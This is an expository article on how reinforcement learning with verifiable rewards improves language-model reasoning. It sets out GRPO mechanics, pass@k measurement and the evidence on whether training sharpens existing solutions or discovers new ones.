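# Sharpening, discovery or chaining: how reinforcement learning improves reasoning in language models

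## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and three explanations of its effect

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. A model attempts the same problem several times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. AI companies have used RLVR heavily since late 2024, mostly for mathematics and programming, and it greatly raises scores in both. How it does so is much less settled. It may only make a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. It may lead the model to solutions it had practically no chance of producing before. Or it may teach the model to link skills it already has, such as proposing an answer and then checking it, into longer procedures.

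All three explanations are about probabilities. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for any problem, a model defines a probability distribution over all the solutions it might write, good and bad. A trace is everything the model writes in working out an answer, including the answer. Each run draws one trace at random from this distribution, so the same model can solve a problem on one try and fail on the next.

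Training makes some reasoning traces more probable and others less, since the probabilities must sum to one. Almost any string of tokens has a probability above zero, including a correct proof that the model would almost never generate in practice. Saying that a model "can" produce a solution is therefore meaningful only with a stated number of tries.

### Sampling, checking, updating

*Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert's textbook chapter on this kind of training, gives two examples of a checker. The first problem asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The model puts its final answer in a box, and a few lines of code extract the number and compare it with 77. The second problem asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers. The checker runs the model's code on inputs with known results and typically gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Neither checker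 evaluates the reasoning, so a muddled trace that reaches 77 by luck gets the same reward as a sound one.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the average reward on a problem is the probability that a trace passes the check. RLVR trains the model to increase this probability, averaged over the training problems.

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a project to build openly documented language models. Developers were already using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores each response. *Tulu 3* kept that objective and replaced the scoring model with a verification function. Lambert, who worked on the project, recalls that the team first meant to call the method reinforcement learning with "ground truth" rewards. But that name implies a single true answer to compare with, and a unit test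 can verify a program even when many different programs would be correct. The underlying idea dates back at least to 2022, when a line of work called STaR began training models on their own correct reasoning.

The question became pressing in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its results. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. To make it, the company applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been through pretraining (learning to predict the next token across a huge body of text), without first showing it worked examples of good reasoning. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning inside the required tags. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 traces per question. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard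 school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The traces also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and in more of them the model rechecked a step or tried another approach. DeepSeek took this as a sign that a model can develop advanced strategies by itself if given the right incentives.

That reading may be correct, but the numbers don't establish it. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that pretraining exposes a model to an enormous amount of mathematics and code. Much of the rechecking and backtracking may therefore have been there from the start, at low probability. V3-Base already succeeded in about one in six attempts at AIME problems, but an accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the remaining problems it would have solved with a few hundred attempts at each.

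### How the algorithm uses the verdicts

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now the common algorithm for RLVR. The company had introduced it a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The algorithm it replaced, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well the model ought to do, so that each result can count as better or worse than expected. GRPO gets that yardstick for free by sampling a group of traces for the same problem and comparing them with one another. Each trace receives a score, its advantage:

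advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the trace, and a negative one lowers it.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct trace gets 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each of the six failures gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. A correct trace has much more influence on the update when success is rare. It would score +2.65 if it were the only correct one of the eight, but +0.38 if seven were correct.

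The part of the update that comes from failed traces is called the negative gradient, and it plays a large role in some explanations of what RLVR does. For instance, *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the growth in trace length to the negative gradient.

Now suppose all eight attempts fail. Every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the problem then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, which moves the model neither toward a solution nor away from its mistakes. A group in which all eight attempts succeed also contributes nothing, because every reward again equals the mean.

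*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives how much a group contributes to the update. If k of G traces are correct, the update points from the average failed trace toward the average successful one. Its strength is √(k(G − k)) / G, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is largest when half the traces are correct and zero when all or none are. Two popular variants of GRPO change how this quantity is used. Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards the groups where it is zero.

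Groups often produce no training signal because their answers are all right or all wrong. If a model solves a problem with probability p, this happens in a group of G answers with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of about 215,000 problems with recorded success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would produce no signal. The share is much higher for hard problems. With DeepSeek's groups of sixteen, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time yields an all-wrong group 85% of the time. One that it solves once in ten thousand tries yields a signal in roughly one group out of 625.

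This arithmetic is a large part of why people doubt that RLVR discovers much, since the algorithm can only reinforce what sampling turns up. But it doesn't prove that RLVR can't discover much, because a model uses the same parameters for every problem. Practice on problems it sometimes solves can shift its behaviour on problems it has never solved, until it samples a correct trace for one of them and that problem starts to contribute to training.

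### Imitation, and whose traces the model imitates

The older way to improve a model's reasoning is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to make a set of good solutions more probable. People often write or select these solutions, and the training uses no rewards or failed attempts. Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) trains the model to imitate solutions in the same way, but uses traces the model wrote itself, after a checker has removed those that end in a wrong answer.

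*DeepSeekMath* describes these methods with a single formula, in which they differ in the source of the traces and the weight given to each. In supervised fine-tuning, the traces come from a fixed collection and the weight is always 1. In RFT, they come from the model, and every correct trace gets the same positive weight while the rest get none. GRPO also uses the model's own traces but weights each by its advantage, which can be negative. The paper also compares plain RFT, which samples once from the starting model, with an online version that keeps sampling from the model as it trains. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the online version performed much better than plain RFT late in training, and GRPO did better still. GRPO's lead over online RFT may not be due only to the negative gradient, because GRPO also got its rewards from a learned scoring model in this test, while RFT used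 a plain correctness rule.

A clearer reason to expect RFT and GRPO to differ is how they treat invalid steps in successful traces. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) observe in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that RFT imitates the whole of a successful trace, so the model learns any invalid step that happened to do no harm along with the useful ones. GRPO doesn't identify which step earned the reward either, but it also trains on failed attempts at the same problem, so a step that appears more often in failures than in successes loses probability overall.

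Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on traces from a stronger model. Lambert describes it as one of the two usual core steps in building a reasoning model, the alternative being a large reinforcement learning run, and DeepSeek released several small models made this way. A teacher's traces can contain methods the student would never have found on its own, whereas in RLVR and RFT the only outside input besides the problems is the grading of the model's own outputs. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) doubt that RLVR adds new reasoning but accept that distillation can.

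Studies of RLVR compare the trained model with its base model, the model before the reinforcement learning under study. In Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the base models had only been pretrained, while in their programming experiments the starting models had already been through fine-tuning or distillation. A behaviour that seems to come from reinforcement learning in one comparison may therefore already be present in the starting model in the other.

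### Measuring what a model can do in many tries

Most arguments about RLVR rest on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled traces is correct. With k = 1, it is ordinary accuracy. With k in the hundreds, it indicates coverage, the set of problems a model can solve within a stated large number of samples. Accuracy and coverage can differ widely. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 hand-written problems. It solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

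The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k traces per problem and look for a success, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n (they used 200), count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k traces that contain no correct one, so the formula amounts to averaging over every set of k that could have come out of the n samples. The final score is the mean over problems.

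Plugging the observed success rate c/n into 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives a biased estimate that is too low on average. With 2 correct traces out of 200 and k = 100, it gives 63%, while the unbiased estimator gives 75%.

If the true success rate p is known, pass@k is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k, and no estimator is needed. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts. Over 256 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. Training that raises the success rate from 1% to 60% adds 59 points to the model's accuracy on that problem but less than eight points to pass@256, so a large gain in accuracy can come with only a small gain in coverage.

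Higher accuracy on a single attempt can even come with a lower score over many attempts. Suppose one model solves every problem in a test 20% of the time, and another always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest. The second is more accurate on a single attempt, 25% against 20%. With 256 attempts per problem (k = 256), the first scores practically 100%, and the second still scores 25%.

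In mathematics, a trace can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and this happens more often as one draws more samples, so Yue and colleagues read some of the traces by hand. Results also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A comparison at a single temperature can therefore favour one model for reasons that have little to do with what either has learned.

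*DeepSeekMath* gave an early hint of the current dispute. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy when it sampled several answers and took a majority vote, but it did not raise pass@k. The paper concluded that the improvement seemed to come from promoting correct answers that were already among the model's candidates "rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities". It also suggested that the result might be due to the training setup, since the problems all came from the earlier fine-tuning stage and the sampling method was basic.

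### Sharpening, discovery and chaining

Sharpening is the explanation that RLVR concentrates probability on solutions the base model already produces. On this view, the model in the example above goes from 1% to 60% because training made the one good trace in a hundred common. Coverage should then stay the same or shrink, since the traces that lose probability may include rare solutions to other problems. Yue and colleagues report that base models overtake their trained versions once k is large enough, and Oh and colleagues find the same pattern in tasks where a model uses tools over many turns.

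According to the discovery explanation, RLVR uses exploration to find solutions that the base model almost never produces. If so, the trained model should solve some problems that the base model fails to solve even with hundreds or thousands of samples.

The chaining explanation of the new behaviour starts from the base model's existing ability to solve a subproblem, verify a step and revise a plan as separate operations. In this view, RLVR teaches the model to run them one after another for longer than before. If so, traces should get longer, and the gains should extend to problems that need more steps than the training problems did.

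| | Sharpening | Discovery | Chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | rises | rises | rises |
| pass@k at large k | flat or falling | rises on problems that the base model failed in every sample | rises where a longer procedure reaches answers that the base model's usual attempts miss |
| Trace length | need not grow, may shrink | no firm prediction | grows |
| Problems longer than those in training | little gain over the base model with many samples | gains if the new method carries over | gains, especially when the model has room to write more |

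The top row is the same for all three explanations, so ordinary benchmark scores cannot distinguish between them. The other rows distinguish them less clearly than the table suggests. Traces could lengthen under pure sharpening if the base model sometimes writes long ones and those are more often correct. Success on longer problems is also ambiguous, because making single steps more reliable, which is the plainest kind of sharpening, can look like a new ability to handle long problems. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps in a row about 35% of the time, but raising its accuracy to 99% per step raises that to about 90%. Most of the experiments that try to separate these effects also use small open models, so their scores are useful for comparing training methods but show little about what the best current systems can do.

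Setlur and Kumar (2025) argue in a blog post that the explanations are compatible. They think sharpening correctly describes much of the published work, but only when traces are kept short (below about 8,000 tokens), the set of training problems is narrow, and the reward is 0 or 1 for the final answer. Under these conditions, the easiest way to earn more reward is to repeat whatever worked. A successful trace becomes more likely, so the model samples it more often, and it becomes more likely again. Setlur and Kumar call this a "rich-gets-richer" effect and say that traces tend to get shorter and less varied as it proceeds. They had seen this effect when training a model on a standard set of 12,000 competition problems with outcome rewards alone. The model rarely solved hard problems that the base model had missed under a large sampling budget, and its pass@k at large k got worse.

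In their account, chaining can lead to discovery. It depends on what they call a verification-generation gap, which means that the model is better at checking an answer than at producing a correct one. Given such a gap, a model that proposes an answer, checks it, finds it wrong and tries again is more likely to end with a correct answer than one that stops at its first attempt. Traces with these retries therefore earn more reward, and training favours traces with more and more rounds of checking and retrying. After enough training, the model writes long, coherent searches that the base model would hardly ever have produced, and these can reach answers that the base model did not.

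The account holds only where a model can tell a right answer from a wrong one, because otherwise it has no basis for choosing between a first attempt and a second. Setlur, Yang and colleagues tested that implication directly. A sceptic could still call the result sharpening, on the grounds that the base model already had every operation in the long trace and gave the trace itself some tiny probability. That argument has some force, but it stretches "already produces" to cover things that nobody would see in a million samples. The three explanations are also not clearly mutually exclusive, since one training run could sharpen on easy problems while chaining its way to new solutions on harder ones.

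The answer affects how developers should divide their computing budget. According to Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, developers should put more of it into pretraining if reinforcement learning mostly sharpens, and more into reinforcement learning if it can genuinely discover.

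## The case for sharpening

If RLVR only sharpens, a base model given enough attempts should solve nearly every problem its trained version solves. Yue and colleagues tested this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and their results are still the main evidence for sharpening.

### Base models overtake their trained versions

The mathematics experiments started with Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, all straight from pretraining. Each was compared with a version that another team had trained with GRPO on two standard problem sets, with a reward based only on whether the answer was correct. The experiments also included two models known for high AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to the AIME. For programming and visual reasoning, the starting models had already been through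 fine-tuning or distillation.

In the mathematics tests, the models sampled at temperature 0.6, with up to 16,384 tokens per trace. They generated 128 samples per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the small AIME and AMC competition sets. The base models' prompts included no worked examples, which put these models at a disadvantage because they often write badly formatted or nonsensical text without examples.

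The trained models solved more problems than their base models with one sample per problem, but the base models caught up and then passed them with tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points, or roughly two dozen problems, with 128 samples per problem. Oat-Zero and DAPO started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on the AIME and still lost the lead. The programming and visual tests showed the same pattern.

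A test of just two problems can show how the curves cross. Suppose the base model solves the easier problem 20% of the time and the harder one 2% of the time. Training raises the easier problem to 90% and drops the harder one to zero. Averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over both problems gives:

| Samples per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 33.4% | 50.0% |
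| 16 | 62.4% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 86.3% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

The trained model is four times as accurate as the base model on a single attempt, but its success rate never exceeds 50%, however many attempts it gets. The base model overtakes it at k = 9 attempts.

The base model's rare successes could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the traces for problems that a model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. The base model used sound reasoning at least once on 24 of them, and the trained model on 23. For the AIME, they first removed problems that a model could sometimes get right without any working, which left 18 of the 30. The base model had seven rare successes among these. One was ambiguous, and five of the other six had a valid trace, compared with four of six for the trained model. These numbers are small,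 but they are evidence against the idea that the base models were mostly guessing. Other researchers dispute more generally whether pass@k with so many attempts measures reasoning ability.

### The same solutions, more often

Crossing curves show only totals, so the trained model could still be solving some problems that the base model never solves. Yue and colleagues found little sign of this. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of about fifty programming problems, the trained model solved one that its fine-tuned starting model missed, but failed on four that the starting model solved.

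Accuracy on individual problems changed as the sharpening explanation predicts. On Minerva, training left fewer problems at 10% or 20% accuracy and many more near 100%. Training also increased the number of problems that the 7B model never solved, which lowers its score at large k.

The paper's boldest claim is that every reasoning path of the trained model already exists in the base model. It supports this with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over the text's tokens. Yue and colleagues sampled 16 traces for each of two AIME problems from the base model and from its trained version. The trained model's traces had low perplexity under the base model, about the same as the base model's own most typical traces.

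Two problems are very few for such a broad claim, and an average over tokens can hide the one step that matters. Suppose a trace of 1,000 tokens depends on a single choice that the base model would make once in a million times. That choice raises the perplexity of the whole trace by only about 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never write the trace. The perplexity test does show that the trained model's text is generally predictable under the base model, but it can't rule out a rare and decisive step.

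Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, found that RLVR shifted models towards the approaches with the highest success rates. They sorted traces by approach, such as checking each step or checking only at the end. Before applying RLVR, they briefly fine-tuned the models to fix the answer format. To measure each approach's success rate, they gave a model part of a trace that used it and let the model finish. In a number puzzle where the model must reach a target by adding and subtracting, each approach succeeded about as often after training as before, so nearly all of the gain came from choosing the better approaches more often. In other tasks, the success rates sometimes changed as well.

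### Other algorithms, longer training and distillation

GRPO might be a poor algorithm, so Yue and colleagues compared it with PPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO. They applied each algorithm directly to the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 olympiad-level problems and eight traces per problem at each step. On 821 held-out problems from the same source, the base model scored 10.2% at pass@1 and 69.1% at pass@256. The six trained models scored between 23.8% and 28.1% at pass@1, and between 67.0% and 69.7% at pass@256.

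So the choice of algorithm mattered little. With all six, the trained model's accuracy was more than 40 points below what it would be if the model reliably solved every problem the base model solves in 256 tries, so by that measure RLVR doesn't sharpen very well.

These scores are weaker evidence for sharpening than the crossing curves, though. Three of the six algorithms slightly beat the base model at k = 256 on the held-out problems, and all six beat it on MATH500, a separate benchmark. Each difference amounts to a handful of problems, so coverage barely changed. It fell more clearly with further training. Between steps 150 and 450, GRPO's pass@1 on the held-out problems rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, while its pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) concludes that, if coverage is the goal, most updates in a standard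 run are overtraining. Some developers, however, report gains in coverage from much longer runs.

Trained models also vary their output less, which could by itself reduce the benefit of extra samples. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was about as random as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still did better at large k, so reduced randomness explains only part of its advantage.

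Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two versions of it, one trained by reinforcement learning and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model stayed clearly above the base model all along the curve, as one would expect after training on a stronger model's traces. So the test can detect an increase in coverage.

Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, looked for the same contrast in the traces themselves. They sampled 256 traces per problem, grouped those with similar wording, and counted the distinct groups among correct and incorrect traces. Their 1.5B models gave these averages per problem:

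| Model | AIME 2024: correct / incorrect | AMC 2023: correct / incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Base (pretrained only) | 4.4 / 88.2 | 15.1 / 52.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.3 / 46.1 | 8.0 / 21.0 |
| After distillation | 22.2 / 82.2 | 26.4 / 36.1 |
| After distillation, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 / 22.6 | 16.8 / 7.6 |

Reinforcement learning mainly reduced the number of groups of incorrect traces. It also left the base model with fewer correct groups, even though more of its 256 traces were correct. Distillation greatly increased the number of correct groups. The last row may explain why developers often use distillation before reinforcement learning.

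Matsutani and colleagues also studied individual steps by grouping similar sentences across all the traces and counting how often each model visited each group. After reinforcement learning, visits fell off about 2.5 times as steeply from the most used steps to the least used, so the model relied on fewer steps. Distillation reduced the steepness to about a third. One weakness is that the first analysis groups traces by their wording, so two phrasings of the same method can count as different solutions. The models were also public releases with different training data, so the training method isn't the only difference between them.

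### What ideal training would do

Before this dispute began, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) used the word "sharpening" in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* for a model that improves without outside feedback. Their scheme relies on a verification-generation gap, meaning that a model can be better at judging responses than at generating good ones. The model scores its own responses, for instance by the total probability it gives each one, and training shifts it towards those with the highest scores. On many tasks, sampling 50 responses and keeping the most probable one beat the usual shortcut of taking the most likely token at every step. Training on the chosen responses then produced the improvement without the extra sampling.

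RLVR differs in an important way, because the checker supplies outside information about which traces are right. But the same mathematics describes both. Suppose training maximises

average reward − β × divergence from the base model

where the divergence (the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence) is the average of log(trained probability / base probability) over the traces that the trained model writes. The number β sets the price of moving away from the base model. At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one trace to another brings no gain, so reward − β × log(trained probability / base probability) must be the same for every trace. Rearranging gives

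trained probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the base model solves a problem 5% of the time and β = 0.2. A correct trace has reward 1, so its weight is multiplied by exp(5), about 148. An incorrect trace has reward 0 and keeps its weight. The correct traces now weigh 0.05 × 148 = 7.4 in total and the incorrect ones 0.95, so the share of correct traces is 7.4 / 8.35, or about 89%.

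Every correct trace gets the same multiplier. If one was ten times as likely as another before training, it still is afterwards. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Invisible Leash* that the total probability of a correct trace can only rise, so pass@k can't fall for any k. In the example with two problems, ideal training at β = 0.2 would raise the success rate from 20% to 97% on the easier problem and from 2% to 75% on the harder one.

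Many training runs drop the penalty. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy becomes the base model restricted to its correct traces. This policy would solve, on every attempt, every problem the base model can solve at all. Actual training falls far short of this. After 450 steps of GRPO, Yue and colleagues' model averaged 42.5% on its training problems, although the base model could solve 67.2% of them within 256 tries.

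Ideal sharpening therefore explains the gain in accuracy but not the crossing curves. Zhou (2026) makes the same point in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* and concludes that the narrowing must come from how training works with limited samples.

### Why coverage shrinks anyway

The formula assumes that training uses every possible trace, but GRPO samples only eight or sixteen at a time. If a problem has a 2% success rate, 85% of groups of eight contain no correct trace and so provide no training signal. Zhou argues that this leaves the problem unprotected while updates on other problems keep changing the shared parameters and making the model more confident in its usual approach. If that drift cuts the success rate to 0.2%, 98.4% of groups contain no correct trace, and the success rate has little chance of recovering.

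A model can get little practice on each problem during reinforcement learning. In Yue and colleagues' comparison of algorithms, training ran for 150 steps of 128 problems each, so the model went through the 2,000 training problems fewer than ten times and made about 77 attempts at each. If its success rate on a problem stayed at 2%, it would produce one or two correct traces on average in the whole run, and about a fifth of such problems would produce none.

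Training also favours responses that are already common, the "rich-gets-richer" effect that Setlur and Kumar described. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) show why, using a simplified model where each possible response has its own adjustable score. The expected push on a response is proportional to its current probability. If two correct responses have probabilities of 30% and 3%, the common one gets ten times the push, so the ratio between their probabilities grows, whereas the ideal policy would keep it fixed. Failed attempts can add to the effect, because when training lowers the probability of a sampled mistake, much of the freed probability goes to other responses that were already likely, right or wrong.

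The reward does not favor keeping a variety of correct solutions. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that once all of a model's probability is on correct traces, the reward is the same however that probability is divided among them. A model that uses one correct method therefore earns the same reward as a model that uses five correct methods, and the details of training determine which one results.

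Losing a method lowers pass@k on problems where only that method worked, but not on problems the remaining method can solve. Nguyen and colleagues found a clear case in Qwen2.5-Math models, which sometimes solve problems by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words worked better on the training problems, so RLVR steadily pushed the models towards it. Code had initially worked better on Minerva, and performance on the problems suited to code dropped. For the 1.5B model, pass@1 on Minerva rose from 16.8% to 24.0% while pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 65.1%.

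They call the general effect negative interference. To a first approximation, an update on one trace changes the log-probability of another by

learning rate × advantage × overlap

where the overlap measures how similarly the two traces depend on the model's parameters. With a negative overlap, learning one solution makes the other less likely. To track this, Nguyen and colleagues saved correct traces from the base model before training and watched their probability during it. It fell steadily, although the ideal policy would have raised the probability of every one of them. Comparing pairs of checkpoints, they found that larger falls went with larger losses in pass@128. That is a correlation, and a general narrowing of the model's style could produce both.

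Their results also support the original finding with different training data. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and the already fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 40,000 problems. At the largest sampling budgets, the GRPO version had lower coverage than its base model in ten of twelve comparisons.

Yue and colleagues tried an obvious remedy, a penalty for moving away from the base model, and found that pass@1 stayed about the same while pass@128 fell much lower. Their coefficient was only 0.001, which hardly constrains the ideal policy because it can still raise the odds of a correct trace over an incorrect one by a factor of exp(1/0.001). The penalty is also averaged over traces that the trained model writes, so a good trace that the model has stopped writing adds almost nothing to it.

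### How far training can move beyond the base model

The "leash" in Wu and colleagues' title is a limit on what training can reach. If the base model gives a correct trace a probability of exactly zero, it never samples that trace, so training never rewards it. The trained model's support, the set of traces it can produce, therefore stays inside the base model's.

This theorem, taken literally, constrains very little, because language models give almost every string a probability above zero. The practical version concerns effective support, which is the set of traces a model can be expected to produce within a stated sampling budget. Training can move traces into or out of effective support, and experiments must determine which happens more often.

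Wu and colleagues therefore counted the problems that seven models gained and lost through reinforcement learning, with up to 8,192 samples per problem in mathematics and up to 2,048 in other subjects. The starting models had already been through fine-tuning or distillation. ProRL-1.5B, which had unusually long reinforcement learning, kept 2,400 problems that its starting model could solve, gained 36 and lost 163. Losses outnumbered gains for all seven models, though sometimes narrowly. A 14B model from the Phi-4 family gained 16 and lost 23. A model may still be able to solve a "lost" problem, because 8,192 failures in a row show with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 0.04%.

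They also trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. The base model's pass@256 on Minerva was 63.2%. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 66.9%, while DAPO lowered it to 55.2%.

Yet on some tasks in Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, ProRL-1.5B solved problems that its starting model did not. On the boxnet task, the starting model solved 34.5% of problems within 16,384 samples and ProRL-1.5B solved 49.2%. ProRL-1.5B had trained on Reasoning Gym puzzles, and Wu and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to combine operations that the starting model could perform only unreliably. It may also have learned to put its answers in the required format, although the researchers had corrected many formatting errors before scoring. On puzzles about family relationships, the starting model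 did better, solving 100% within 1,024 samples, while ProRL-1.5B solved 88%.

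## Similar gains without training, or from uninformative rewards

If a model improves almost as much without being told which answers are right, it could probably solve the problems already. This second argument for sharpening doesn't depend on counting rare successes. Researchers have tested this idea by changing how they sample from a model, changing its weights at random, and training it on rewards that have little or nothing to do with correctness.

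### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed how they sampled traces from a model without changing the model itself. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw each whole trace with a probability proportional to p^α, where p is the probability the model gives that trace. They mostly used α = 4, so a trace that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method doesn't use correct answers.

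Lowering the temperature to 1/4 also raises probabilities to the fourth power, but one token at a time, without accounting for what can come later. Suppose a trace can start with opening A, which has a probability of 0.4 and one possible continuation, or with opening B, which has a probability of 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations. The trace through A has a probability of 0.4, and each trace through B has a probability of 0.06.

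| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Fourth power of whole traces | 0.4^4 = 0.0256 | 10 × 0.06^4 ≈ 0.00013 | about 99.5% |
| Fourth power token by token | 0.4^4 = 0.0256 | 0.6^4 = 0.1296 | about 16.5% |

Lowering the temperature makes A less likely, while power sampling makes it almost certain. Karan and Du argue that power sampling suits reasoning, where a likely first step can leave the model with only unlikely continuations.

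Sampling from this distribution exactly would require a sum over every possible trace, so they used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only needs to compare two traces at a time. The model first writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it. The new version replaces the old one with probability

min(1, [p(new)^α × q(new → old)] / [p(old)^α × q(old → new)])

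where q is the chance that the rewriting step turns one version into the other. After ten such attempts, the model adds another block, and so on up to 3,072 tokens.

Karan and Du compared the results with those from GRPO training on competition mathematics. MATH500 contains 500 competition problems, and HumanEval is Chen and colleagues' programming test for Codex.

| Model | Test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
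|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

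For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling recovers 87% of GRPO's gain on MATH500, but low temperature alone recovers 67%. Much of the apparent effect of training is therefore the difference between sampling the same model at full randomness and sampling it at a lower temperature. The Phi-3.5 rows are not very informative, because GRPO barely improved that model even on the kind of problem used in training.

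Power sampling generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Later samplers are designed to draw from the same distribution much faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a more than tenfold reduction in latency, and *Power-SMC* (2026) reports speed-ups of up to 17.6 times.

Power sampling favours likely traces whether or not they are correct, whereas ideal RLVR favours all correct traces equally. If a wrong trace has a probability of 20% and a correct one 5%, raising these probabilities to the fourth power makes the wrong trace 256 times as likely as the correct one, rather than four times. The success of power sampling on MATH500 therefore implies that these models' likely traces are mostly correct there, which may not be true on harder problems.

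### Two tokens at the start

An even smaller intervention can be enough. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first two tokens of each response and let the model write the rest. They chose the tokens by listing 20 openings the model was likely to write, sampling 16 responses from each on 30 training problems, and keeping the opening whose final answers agreed most often. This step didn't use correct answers either.

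For the base model Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening was a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". It raised accuracy on MATH500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the level of its trained version. Olmo's average response grew from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but length doesn't explain the gain, because some other openings produced responses twice as long and lowered accuracy below the model's normal level.

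Wang and colleagues then trained both models with GRPO. The probability of the "Okay" opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and that of "Alright," from 0.04 to 0.58. Given the same preceding text, the base and trained models differed mainly in their predictions for the first two tokens. When the Olmo base model continued from openings the trained model had written, it matched the trained model's accuracy.

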